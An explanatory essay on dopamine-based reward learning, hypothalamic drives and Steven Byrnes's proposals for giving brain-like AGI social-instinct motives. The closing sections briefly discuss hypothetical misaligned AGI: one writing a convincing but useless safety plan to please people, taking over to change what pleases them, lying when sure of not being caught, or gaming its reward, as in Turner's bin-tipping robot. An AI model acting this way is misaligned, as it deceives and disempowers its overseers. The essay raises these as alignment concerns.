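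However, a single error signal leaves a lot out. The monkeys' dopamine neurons responded much the same way to apple and to juice. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal learning only from this signal might approach food when thirsty, so other circuits have to identify the reward. Their model also needed a separate internal signal for each moment after the light, and they admitted that researchers knew virtually nothing about how the brain produces such signals.

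### A subtraction in the wiring

The recordings resemble the formula, but they don't show how the brain calculates δ. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the calculation in the circuit itself. They trained mice with two odours but no water. On 75% of trials with one odour, they followed it with light that triggered release from dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Nothing followed the other odour.

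The dopamine neurons gradually began to respond to the first odour, and their activity dipped when the stimulation did not come. D1 cells in the nucleus accumbens also became more responsive to that odour, but D2 cells did not. The D1 cells did not respond directly to the dopamine, so their activity looked like a value estimate, not an error. These effects were small. The dopamine neurons' response to the odour was about 5% as large as their response to an unexpected drop of water.

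Campbell and colleagues then tested how the D1 cells affect dopamine. They stimulated these cells in untrained mice in seven patterns, such as steady pulses and rising or falling ramps, and measured dopamine. Dopamine jumped when steady stimulation began and dropped when the stimulation ended. While strong stimulation continued, dopamine settled slightly below its normal level. The formula predicts this too, because if the value stays at 1 and γ is 0.9, the error is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at every step.

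A model that performed one such subtraction accounted for about 81% of the variation in dopamine release in held-out data, and more complicated models did no better. The pathway from D1 cells to dopamine neurons therefore seems to compare present activity with activity a moment earlier, even in an animal that has learned nothing about the task. The model also estimated γ at about 0.53 per second, which means a reward one second away counts for roughly half as much as an immediate one. Another experiment in mice had given 0.56, but a third gave about 0.9.

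### Predicting more than an average

In the juice example, V is a single number that settles at the average reward. A signal that always brings 5 drops therefore ends up with the same value as one that brings 0 or 10 with equal probability, although a cautious animal might prefer the sure 5 drops. AI researchers dealt with this by training many predictors at once, some more optimistic than others.

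A predictor becomes optimistic if it learns more from good surprises than from bad ones. Call its two learning rates α⁺ and α⁻. If the reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the predictor stops changing on average when

½ α⁺(10 − V) = ½ α⁻V, so V = 10 × α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

With equal rates, V is 5, the true average. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, V is 7.5, and if it is a third of α⁻, V is 2.5. *Distributional reinforcement learning* uses a set of such predictors to describe the range of possible rewards and how likely each is.

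Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for such predictors in earlier recordings from mice. In one task, six mice received a random amount of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. If every dopamine neuron compared rewards with the same average, they would all switch from firing less than usual to firing more than usual at about the same amount. But when 5 microlitres arrived, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly more than usual and 10 fired significantly less.

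In another task with five other mice, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 neurons, ten had an optimistic response to the 50% odour, closer to their response to the 90% odour, and nine had a pessimistic one, closer to their response to the 10% odour. Chance alone would have produced about three such neurons in total. Neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises also tended to need more water before they responded to it as a good surprise, as the formula requires.

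These are small samples, but researchers have since found related patterns elsewhere. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* describes optimistic and pessimistic neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates. In *Nature* in 2025, Adam Lowet and colleagues reported that cells in the mouse striatum distinguish odours that predict rewards with the same average but different variation. D1 cells mostly carried information about the best outcomes and D2 cells about the worst. Destroying the dopamine supply disrupted the information about variation but left the average intact. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* presents a computer model with a similar division, in which D1 and D2 cells learn separate values and weight good and bad surprises differently.

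Neurons also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. A single value can be the same for a small reward soon and a larger one later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 after one second and a reward of 2 after two seconds are both worth 0.5. A second predictor with γ = 0.8 values them at 0.8 and 1.28, so the two predictors together distinguish them.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded from 50 dopamine neurons in eight mice. Four odours announced water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or about 9.4 seconds. Some neurons responded much less to the odours that signalled long delays, while the responses of others differed less between odours. Masset and colleagues could work out from all the responses together when the mice expected water, and did so better than with a model that gave every neuron the same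 γ. Neurons that discounted delayed rewards more steeply in this task also tended to do so in a different one. In the same issue of *Nature*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, combined the two ideas and reported that dopamine neurons together map both the size and the timing of future rewards.

Some dopamine signals may not concern reward. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues, also in *Nature* in 2025, trained mice to move left or right depending on a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine followed an *action prediction error*, the difference between the movement a mouse made and how strongly it had come to expect that movement after that sound. This signal strengthens whatever the animal usually does, whether or not doing it brings a reward. In their model, a mouse could not learn the task from this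 signal alone, but together with reward prediction errors the signal turned a successful choice into a stable habit. A model with an actor and one critic is therefore not enough to describe the whole striatum.

### A rival account of dopamine

Other researchers think the prediction-error theory is wrong even for the part of the striatum where its support has been strongest. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals learn mainly by looking backwards. Someone who gets ill after a large dinner can look for the cause by thinking back over what they ate, without having made a prediction about each dish. Similarly, an animal that gets a reward could search its memory for events that came before the reward more often than chance would explain. On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

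The two ways of learning usually give the same answer. They give different answers if, for example, a bell rings ten times and food follows every time, but food also arrives another ten times without the bell. Looking forwards, the bell predicts food perfectly, but looking backwards, the bell came before only half of the food. Jeong and colleagues ran a version of this test in mice, and the dopamine response to the signal declined faster than when they stopped giving the reward.

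It was one of eleven tests. In the simplest, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. Prediction errors should be largest at first, when the drops are a complete surprise, and then shrink slightly as the mice learn to expect sugar water in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the response did not grow merely because they were slow to discover that they liked sugar water.

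In another test, Jeong and colleagues gave mice one signal, then a second signal, then a reward, and suppressed their dopamine neurons from the second signal until the reward. Every mouse still learned that the first signal was good. A standard temporal-difference learner should have failed to learn this, because the positive errors would never reach the first signal.

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether dopamine activity shifts gradually from the juice back to the light during training, as it should if it signals prediction errors. If the juice example has an extra moment between the light and the juice, the only error on the first trial is at the juice. An error appears at the extra moment on the second trial, and at the light only on the third. Jeong and colleagues saw no gradual shift, although Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues had reported one in mice a few months earlier.

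The weak point in this case is that a temporal-difference learner's predictions depend on how it divides experience into situations. Jeong and colleagues concede that some other division might fit their data. They reply that nobody can test a theory whose supporters can choose any division they like. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the brain uses the backward method. They also measured dopamine only in the core of the nucleus accumbens.

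Lechen Qian and colleagues found that unannounced extra rewards weakened a learned association between a signal and a reward more than extra rewards that followed a different signal. They took this as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls that conclusion premature, because animals may partly treat the two signals as the same. The announced rewards would then still seem to follow the original signal, which would protect the association.

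In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, the group behind the rival account taught mice that a tone predicts sugar water (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). The gap between trials was 60 seconds for one group and 600 for the other. The mice with short gaps learned after 94 trials on average, and the mice with long gaps after 8.8. Both groups trained for about an hour a day, which fit 50 trials with short gaps or 6 with long ones, so both needed between one and a half and two hours in total. Spacing the trials ten times further apart therefore made no clear difference to the total training time the mice needed.

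Standard temporal-difference models don't predict this, because the modeller sets the learning rate. The backward account explains it more naturally. In that account, as *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes it, the memory connecting a reward to an earlier event fades more slowly when rewards are further apart. A defender of prediction errors could add a rule that raises the learning rate when rewards are rare, but would then have to explain where the rule comes from.

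Researchers also disagree about what kinds of learning dopamine supports. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a signal after a reward instead of before it. Animals still learned to associate the signal with that particular reward, unless the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to signal. The researchers concluded that dopamine errors teach the brain about events in general, not just about their value. Dopamine also affects movement within seconds, and *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* describes how hard it is to tell whether a given signal serves learning, movement or both. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* reports that some dopamine neurons respond to striking events unrelated to reward,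 often while also signalling a prediction error.

Most of these researchers accept that dopamine helps the striatum learn. They disagree about which quantity dopamine signals and whether that quantity is the same everywhere.

### Algorithms that AI already has

AI researchers often had the algorithm before neuroscientists found evidence of it in the brain. Temporal-difference learning was an early case. Methods for predicting whole distributions of reward had also been published in AI by 2010, and by 2017 such methods were setting records on Atari games. Dabney and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, say that distributional methods can at least double the performance of deep learning systems, a gain achieved before they looked at the mice.

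The algorithm also came first in the work on timescales. The mathematician and neuroscientist Alexandre Pouget devised it, and the Harvard group then applied it to its recordings, according to AlphaGalileo's *An algorithm reveals how our brain is motivated*. Masset and colleagues cite earlier AI work that used several discount factors to improve deep reinforcement learning. They suggest that their findings could lead to more efficient algorithms, but their own simulations mostly show advantages that follow from the mathematics and would hold whether or not mice use the algorithm.

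Engineers could still use neuroscience to decide which of their ideas deserve more attention. A method that also evolved in brains is probably useful for more than Atari games. But this guidance would help much less than a new algorithm, and engineers can usually find out whether a method works by running it.

The result from Burke and colleagues is a better candidate for something new, since it began with animals. If it helps AI, it would probably do so where rewards are rare and experience is hard to collect, as when a robot has to practise in the real world. But the mice with long gaps learned more only per reward, not per hour, and a program that did the same would be more likely to draw the wrong lesson from one lucky success. An engineer could work from a one-sentence description of the rule and have a test running within a day.

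### Deciding what to remember

People who expect more from the basal ganglia often point to abilities beyond choosing movements. The frontal cortex has loops through the basal ganglia like those of the motor areas, so the same circuit might choose what to think about or what to remember. In Patel's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher, suggests the circuit might choose to let one part of the cortex communicate with another, or to drop one memory and start a new one.

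Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank built a detailed model of this idea in 2006. They tested it on a task in which a person watches a stream of digits and letters and responds to a target. If the last digit was a 1, the target is an X straight after an A. If it was a 2, the target is a Y straight after a B. The person has to remember the digit while taking in and discarding many letters.

In the model, the basal ganglia work as a set of gates. When cells in the direct pathway fire, a gate opens and a new item replaces whatever a patch of prefrontal cortex was holding. Otherwise, the patch keeps its contents. The model uses a dopamine-like error signal to learn which items to let in, and gradually comes to store digits and letters in different patches and update them at different times.

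The model learned the task about as well as the best engineering methods of the time, including the LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published in 1997. Gating was therefore another idea AI already had, although the LSTM uses backpropagation to learn when to open its gates, while O'Reilly and Frank's model uses reward.

Transformers made this kind of gating less important. Because attention covers all the recent text, a transformer doesn't have to decide in advance what to store. But some tasks are too long for its context, the text it can take in at once, so an agent that works for weeks has to choose what to write in its notes. Developers can train that choice with reinforcement learning, without copying the brain's circuit. O'Reilly's models would help more if the brain turns out to have an unusually good way of judging, when information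 arrives, whether it will matter later. It remains unclear how the basal ganglia would make that judgement, because the information it depends on comes from the cortex.

### What about value functions?

A more serious gap may be that many published recipes for training language models to reason don't use a critic. In GRPO, a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes several answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two out of eight are right. The average is 0.25, so in a simplified version each right answer gets an adjusted score of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then applies an answer's adjusted score to every token in it, including any false starts in an answer that came out right.

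Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and head of Safe Superintelligence, discussed value functions on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025. A model may take a thousand steps to reach an answer that can be marked right or wrong. A good value function could show much earlier that an approach was hopeless, and the model could learn from that immediately. Sutskever suggested that emotions do something similar for people. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still talk well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

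Marblestone agrees that it is strange that language models don't use value functions. He thinks their reinforcement learning methods are cruder than the ones DeepMind used for Atari games a decade earlier.

However, engineers left the critic out on purpose. Earlier methods for training language models on human feedback had one. DeepSeek's researchers dropped it because it was typically about as large as the language model itself, and so used a lot of memory, and because a critic is hard to train when only the end of an answer gets a score. The AI industry already knows what a value function is, but it lacks one that needs little memory and computation and works well on long, open-ended tasks.

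It is doubtful that the basal ganglia hold the answer. In the model that Schultz and colleagues used, the critic's estimate is a weighted sum:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each *x* is a signal about the situation, and dopamine adjusts the weights *w*. In one simulation, a simple creature had three signals, for how much blue, green and red it could see. Once it had learned which coloured blocks held the most reward, three weights were enough to guide where it looked. Judging whether a business plan is sound would require signals for things like a supplier's honesty, which the brain would have to build in the cortex. A very simple critic might do well with such signals, but even a perfect copy of the brain's critic would do badly without them.

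Sutskever's example supports the same conclusion. It closely resembles a well-known case described by the neurologist Antonio Damasio, in which the patient's damage was in the frontal cortex, not the basal ganglia. Sutskever also said that anything a system can do with a value function it could probably do without one, only more slowly. He thought a more basic problem was that AI generalises much worse than people do.

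Marblestone also thinks the brain's advantage lies elsewhere. In his view, the basal ganglia probably do very simple reinforcement learning with a small set of possible actions, while the cortex learns its own model of when rewards come and can use it to plan. He suspects AI researchers have paid too little attention to the many specific reward and training signals that evolution built into the brain.

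### A parts list for the basal ganglia

Neuroscientists are producing much more detailed data about this circuit. The BRAIN Initiative, a large US research programme, has supported an atlas of basal ganglia cells that The Transmitter's *Cortex* page calls a "parts list". The project includes a standard system for naming cells and is meant to prepare for an atlas of the whole primate brain.

A parts list can show which genes each kind of cell uses, and so which receptors it has and which chemical messengers can affect it. It can also show whether the D1 cells in the ventral striatum are the same kind as those in the dorsal striatum, and whether monkeys and people share these kinds of cells. If some cells had receptors that play no role in the standard model, theorists would know that the model was incomplete.

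The list cannot show what the cells calculate. Even if it included every gene used by the D1 cells and dopamine neurons that Campbell and colleagues studied, nobody could tell from it that the pathway between them subtracts one moment's value from the next. The researchers found that out by stimulating one group of cells and recording from the other. A list of genes also leaves out connection strengths, signal timing and what the animal has learned.

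The atlas should still make experiments on function easier. Campbell and colleagues could stimulate D1 cells but not D2 cells only because the two kinds use different genes, which let them make only one kind sensitive to light. Each newly identified cell type gives researchers another possible target. These targets are likely to matter sooner for medicine than for AI, since Parkinson's and Huntington's diseases both damage the basal ganglia.

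### Learning from reward and calculating it

Even if we understood this circuit completely, we would still be missing the reward term, *r*, in the temporal-difference error, because the circuit receives *r* from elsewhere. In the experiments, researchers supplied juice or sugar water, and the animal's brain determined how rewarding it was. Campbell and colleagues instead released dopamine directly, and the D1 cells learned to respond to an odour that had never led to anything a mouse could want.

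Byrnes sharply distinguishes how reward changes a learner from how the brain calculates reward. The striatum and its dopamine supply mostly do the learning. They don't explain why juice is worth more to a thirsty monkey than to one that has just drunk, or why a person cares about a friend's good opinion. Byrnes looks for those explanations in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

A better actor or critic based on this research would help an AI system pursue any reward its designers gave it, such as a high score in a video game, a profit or a patient's recovery, but it would not help the designers choose what to reward.

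## Where does the brain's reward come from, and could it serve as a model for AI motives?

Because thirst makes juice more rewarding, the brain's reward function has to depend on the state of the body as well as on what the animal gets. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a simple rule for this, in which the reward from an event is the amount by which it reduces a need. In one version, the strength of a need is the square of the shortfall. If an animal is *d* units short of water and drinks one unit, then

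r = d² − (d − 1)²

An animal that is ten units short gets a reward of 100 − 81 = 19, while one that is two units short gets only 4 − 1 = 3 from the same drink.

### Hunger

Neuroscientists have worked out much of the brain's circuit for hunger. The hypothalamus contains a small group of cells called AgRP neurons, after a protein they make, which signal that the body is short of energy. According to *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?*, animals eat when experimenters activate these neurons and largely stop eating when experimenters silence or destroy them. Animals find the activation unpleasant when there is no food around.

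AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, don't connect directly to the dopamine neurons of the midbrain, so it was unclear how hunger makes food more rewarding. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) activated AgRP neurons in mice with a drug and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Activation alone did not raise dopamine, but dopamine rose much more than usual when food appeared. Activation also reduced the dopamine response to cocaine and did not increase the response to a plastic tube. The response to food depended partly on learning, as a new chocolate-flavoured pellet had only a modest effect the first time and a much larger one once the mice had some experience of it.

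After the activation, dopamine neurons received spontaneous inhibitory signals about half as often, 0.62 times a second instead of 1.32. AgRP neurons increase the dopamine response to food largely by silencing a group of cells in another part of the hypothalamus. When Bacharach and colleagues silenced those cells directly, food again produced more dopamine and the mice ate more. The dopamine mattered most at the start of a meal. Suppressing dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food appeared reduced eating over the next half-hour, while suppressing them from minute 10 to minute 15 made no difference.

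These experiments show how a bodily need can change the dopamine response to food, but not exactly where the brain calculates *r*. Since dopamine seems to signal a prediction error, hunger might raise the reward itself, the learned value of the food, or both. Hunger also affects dopamine differently in different parts of the brain. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* reports that in the tail of the striatum, AgRP neurons reduce the dopamine response to new objects, and mice explore those objects more.

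### The need for company

Mice seem to need company much as they need food. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, kept adult female mice alone for up to five days, then reunited them with a sibling for ten minutes. (Isolated males tend to fight or mate, which would have confused the results.) The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its sibling. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days.

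Tiny microscopes implanted in the hypothalamus revealed two groups of neurons. One group, the isolation neurons, was active while a mouse was alone and fell quiet when its companion arrived. The other group, the reunion neurons, did the opposite.

Liu and colleagues then used light to switch each group on and off. When they activated the isolation neurons in mice that had company, the mice sought more contact. The mice also avoided a chamber where these neurons were activated, which suggests the activity was unpleasant. Switching the same neurons off in isolated mice reduced their interest in company. Activating the reunion neurons also made isolated mice seek less contact, but the mice liked the chamber where it happened. The reunion neurons mostly inhibit the isolation neurons. They also connect to the midbrain area that supplies dopamine to the nucleus accumbens, where dopamine rose when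 the mice were reunited.

Switching off the reunion neurons during a reunion should have prolonged the contact, but it didn't. The method may have missed some of the neurons, or mice may have another way to register that they have had enough company.

The experimenters also tested how the circuit detects company. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider, but not touch them, later behaved as if they had been alone. The experimenters then let isolated mice run through a tunnel lined with soft cloth. Thirty trips made the mice less eager for company, while thirty trips through a bare tunnel did not. The cloth quieted more than 90% of the isolation neurons and activated about 35% of the reunion neurons.

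So a mouse's need for company depends partly on a crude signal, gentle touch, and cloth can partly satisfy that need. Touch may matter less in some mice, since a less sociable strain showed no preference for the cloth tunnel. Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025) reported in *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* that the effects of isolation can also depend on sex and context.

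### How can genes reward an idea?

A kind letter from a friend can make a person feel better without any touch. Genes can specify a detector for touch, which always arrives through nerves in the skin, but not one for "Rita is impressed with me", because the brain learns who Rita is only after birth. Ilya Sutskever told Patel that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes such high-level desires. Marblestone later gave Patel the example that he would be embarrassed if the AI researcher Yann LeCun heard him describe LeCun's theory badly, although neither LeCun nor podcasts existed when the human brain evolved.

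Byrnes's proposed answer is easiest to follow with spiders:

1. When the brainstem's visual centre detects something small and dark skittering towards the body, it triggers a flinch and a negative reward.
2. A learned predictor, perhaps in the amygdala, receives signals from the cortex and learns to anticipate the flinch.
3. The cortex has a concept of spiders, which is often active just before a flinch, so the predictor comes to respond to the concept. It will then also respond when somebody says "there's a spider on your back".
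4. The predictor's output goes to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which can issue a negative reward even though their own detectors have found nothing.

Like the critic, the predictor can add up weighted signals from the cortex and learn by correcting its errors. After each moment, the weight on a signal *x* changes by α(f − p)x, where α is the learning rate, *p* is the predictor's output, and *f* is 1 if there was a flinch and 0 if there wasn't. Unlike the critic's estimate, the predictor's output helps determine the reward.

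Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) explains why the predictor matters, using the example of a person who sees a spider and shuts their eyes. If negative reward came only from the brainstem's visual detector, the negative reward would stop at once, and the person would learn that shutting their eyes is a good way to deal with spiders. With the predictor, the negative reward continues as long as the person believes a spider is nearby.

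One problem with this rule is that the weights shrink each time the person thinks of a spider and doesn't flinch. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a single signal of strength 1, an output of 1 would fall to 0.125 after three such thoughts. Byrnes therefore supposes that the brain varies the learning rate, so that the predictor learns mainly at informative moments. People lose some fears by facing them repeatedly, so the brain can't prevent all such unlearning. How it chooses these moments is one of the less certain parts of the theory.

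The brain learns to react to friends in much the same way as it learns to react to spiders, but with more steps. The brainstem can detect faces, voices and touch, and a predictor learns which thoughts go with them, so that just thinking of a friend, Rita, can signal that a person is involved. Imagining that she is disappointed also produces a faint, brief feeling of disappointment. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes tries to explain how circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem could combine such signals to reward or punish a thought about somebody else's feelings. Those circuits would not need any information about Rita in particular.

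### Sympathy and approval

In late 2025, Byrnes divided the rewards from this hypothetical circuit into four kinds. When Ann thinks about Bob, the kind of reward she gets depends on whether she sees him as a friend and whether he is thinking about her.

| | Bob is not thinking about Ann | Bob is thinking about Ann |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob is a friend** | *Sympathy reward*: Ann feels good if Bob is happy and bad if he suffers | *Approval reward*: Ann feels good if Bob thinks well of her and bad if he doesn't |
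| **Bob is an enemy** | *Schadenfreude reward*: Ann feels good if Bob suffers | *Provocation reward*: Ann enjoys picking a fight with Bob |

Sympathy reward makes Ann feel bad when Bob is unhappy, which gives her a reason to help him. But she can also escape the bad feeling by looking away, or by persuading herself that he is doing fine or doesn't matter. Byrnes therefore thinks that the reward that produces compassion also encourages people to dehumanise those who suffer. When sympathy does lead to help, the help may be unwelcome. Sympathy reward alone would favour slipping a perfect antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes.

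*Social drives 2* (2025) says approval reward stops most people from doing that. It makes them want to help in ways that others appreciate, and to follow the norms of those they admire. Thirteen-year-olds, for instance, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Since a thought can be rewarding by itself, people also enjoy imagining how good they would look to someone they admire. Byrnes guesses that a typical person does this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing, and that it is the source of pride. It might also explain why people follow rules when nobody is watching. A lie may feel bad even when the liar knows it will stay secret, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious despite knowing that the spider can't get out.

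The evidence is much better for the first steps of this theory than for the last. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, from Byrnes's introductory series, notes that rodent experiments have clearly shown that groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can control inborn social reactions. Byrnes expects that two further groups mark another person as a friend or an enemy and inhibit each other, like the neurons for hunger and fullness, but he says that these are "not yet known to science". He attributes loneliness to a separate circuit, so the isolation and reunion neurons are not evidence for these two groups. He also concedes that two, three or seven circuits could produce the behaviour he attributes to one. His case for approval reward rests largely on how much everyday behaviour it would explain, and other theories might explain that behaviour too.

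There are at least two rival accounts of empathy. In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that empathy needs no special circuit. He thinks a brain that has learned to predict its own rewards will apply those predictions to other people, because their situations resemble its own. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If Ann reacts to a stranger's stubbed toe but it never hurts her, she should soon stop reacting, unless something keeps producing real rewards.

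In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes the common view that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for following rules, and proposes a cultural explanation. Her argument counts only partly against Byrnes's theory, because approval reward is a general drive and doesn't contain any rules. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives separate reasons to think that approval and disapproval spread norms by acting as reward and punishment.

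If Millidge is right, an AGI might acquire empathy without a special reward. If human motives come mostly from culture, an AGI's training data would matter more than its reward function.

### Marblestone's case for studying reward

Marblestone thinks AI has most to learn from the brain about reward. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals (reward and anything else that determines what a network learns to do), and argues that engineers have largely mastered the first two. Language models learn mostly from one simple signal, but he suspects that evolution gave the brain many, for different areas and stages of development, which together act as a curriculum.

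His claim fits the finding that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain most of the brain's cell types, since many specialised signals would need many specialised circuits. But he says it is still a hunch, and he told Patel that it is hard to say what experiment should come next.

*The Reward Problem* takes nearly the opposite view. It extends Sutton's bitter lesson to reward and argues that researchers should stop writing reward functions by hand. This may well be good advice for making AI more capable. If a curriculum helps a system learn, an automated search could probably find a good one by trying many. The advice is less helpful for choosing an AGI's motives, because a search needs a measure of success, and people would still have to choose that measure.

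Marblestone's thesis also makes research on reward circuits harder to classify as safety work. A signal like the one that makes babies pay attention to faces might help an AI become kind, but it might also help the AI learn faster from less data.

### Two ways to choose an AGI's motives

*Two paths forward*, another part of Byrnes's introductory series, describes two ways to give a brain-like AGI acceptable motives. For a *controlled AGI*, the makers decide what it should try to do, then design its reward function and training to produce that aim. For example, they might want it to design a better battery and otherwise leave the world alone. A *social-instinct AGI* would have a reward function based on the drives behind human kindness, and would form many of its own aims, as a child does. The two approaches can overlap.

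By 2026 Byrnes had become much more pessimistic about the controlled route than about social instincts, although the controlled route sounds safer because it leaves less to the AGI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he writes that he has some idea how to make an AGI pursue simple or concrete things, but no idea how to make it pursue something like "what people would want if they knew more". Simple aims can go badly wrong. Suppose people ask an AGI for a plan to make later AI safe. If it wants them to be pleased with its answer, it will write a convincing plan, whether or not the plan would work. If it wants them to be pleased in the long run, it might do better to take over and change what pleases them.

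Human social instincts have produced some decent people, so *Reward Function Design* treats them as proof that a reward function can produce a learner that isn't ruthless. Byrnes does not want to copy all of them. He would probably leave out spite by making the AGI regard everyone as a friend, though an AGI that has never felt spite might find it harder to recognise in others. He would want both sympathy and approval, because an AGI with sympathy alone might decide that the best future is one in which everybody lies strapped to a table on a heroin drip.

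How an AGI acquires its pride would also matter. Byrnes compares two ways that a hypothetical person, Bob, might become a proud wine expert. Bob might do it to win the approval of friends who admire wine experts. Or he might love wine, come to admire other people who love it, and then take pride in being like them. An AGI that became honest in the first way might learn only to seem honest, because seeming honest wins approval. Byrnes therefore prefers the second way. He imagines an AGI that hates being confused, so it admires people who work out the truth and explain it clearly, and takes pride in doing the same.

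This AGI would study the dangers of more powerful AI and discuss the options with people, including when they disagreed with it. Byrnes calls this his favourite plan but says he expects it to fail. In his scenario, somebody has already built a powerful brain-like AGI that lies and cheats, and others are at most a year or two behind.

### Tyrants, teddy bears and cloth tunnels

Sociopaths and tyrants are an obvious problem for anyone who wants to model an AI's motives on human ones. Byrnes thinks that sociopaths, or at least the calm, calculating kind, have unusually weak physical reactions to other people, and that these reactions normally amplify sympathy and approval reward. If so, sociopaths show what happens when the social rewards are nearly absent. Some of them start companies or do good science, so intelligence evidently doesn't produce kindness by itself. But this explanation depends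 on the same untested hypothesis about a brain circuit as the rest of his theory.

Tyrants are harder to explain away, because many of them may have had normal instincts but great power. The desire for approval might keep people honest only because others can catch them lying and shame them. An AGI far cleverer than anyone around it could often be sure of getting away with a lie. Byrnes, who was undecided about this for a long time, thinks fear of being caught isn't the main reason he is honest himself. He is uncomfortable with lies that nobody would mind, and he is willing to annoy people when he is confident that he is right. People also take pride in living up to Jesus or a fictional hero. They can't brainwash such a figure into approving of them, so this kind of pride gives them no reason to seek power over anyone.

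Byrnes's historical example is less persuasive. He says Lee Kuan Yew held a great deal of power in Singapore for thirty years and stayed "pretty sane and humble". But Lee's government detained political opponents for years without trial, and Lee still had to deal with elections, colleagues and other countries. Byrnes concludes only that some good motives can survive a huge imbalance of power, and that they won't arise automatically.

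People who badly want power are more likely to get it, so rulers are not a fair sample of humanity. Engineers could try to give an AGI a better temperament, but they would need to know how differences in inborn drives produce different adults. No theory explains this yet, and Byrnes hopes to work on one next. A mistake could also be more serious in an AGI than in one person. Human societies survive bad people partly because others resist them, but a million copies of one AGI might all have the same fault.

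Another difficulty is whom the AGI would care about. Human social instincts evolved in small groups and seem to rely on cues such as faces and voices. Byrnes worries both that an AGI might care as little about people as people do about bacteria, and that it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Engineers could give an AGI far better face and voice detectors than the brainstem has. But the mice in the cloth tunnel show that a crude signal can be triggered by something other than what it evolved to detect. An AGI that was good at finding easy sources of reward might likewise find something other than people that triggers its detectors.

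### A different body and upbringing

The same drives can also produce different results in different lives. Grammer, Dryer and colleagues (2026), in *Extended amygdala orchestrates social motivation in socially isolated mice*, found that mice isolated for a long period when young became fearful and hesitant around other mice and less motivated to approach them. The adult mice that Liu's group isolated for a few days became keener on company. An AGI's childhood would be stranger than either, because it would have no human body, might think much faster than the people around it, and could learn from millions of conversations at once.

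*Two paths forward* argues that raising an AGI in a loving family would not be enough to make it safe, because without the right inborn drives it would have no reason to absorb the family's values. Liu's mice illustrate how much inborn differences can matter. Six strains went through the same isolation but differed greatly in how much company they sought afterwards.

Byrnes suggests having a social-instinct AGI watch a lot of video to learn to recognise human emotions, then talk with people whose approval it would come to want. It is unclear how its reward function would identify those emotions. A person's brain can do this because the person has similar feelings. An AGI without such feelings would need another method, and Byrnes leans towards having engineers search its network for the concepts it has learned and label them by hand.

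### Reward and what the learner wants

An AI with a perfect copy of the human reward function and a good upbringing might still not develop the intended values. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that people often mistake reward for what a learner wants. In a typical reinforcement learning algorithm, reward is a number that strengthens whatever computation led to it, so the learner's eventual aims depend on that computation.

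Suppose an office robot gets a reward each time a piece of rubbish lands in the bin. It might come to want a tidy floor or to want rubbish in the bin, and it could have either motive without wanting the reward signal itself. While the floor is untidy, nobody could tell which motive it had. Once the office is clean, a robot that wanted rubbish in the bin might tip the bin out and refill it.

Turner's argument is partly reassuring because it gives a reason to doubt that every capable AGI will try to seize control of its own reward. Similarly, most people don't want to try heroin, even if they believe it would feel wonderful. But the argument also means that choosing a reward function is not enough to choose the AGI's values.

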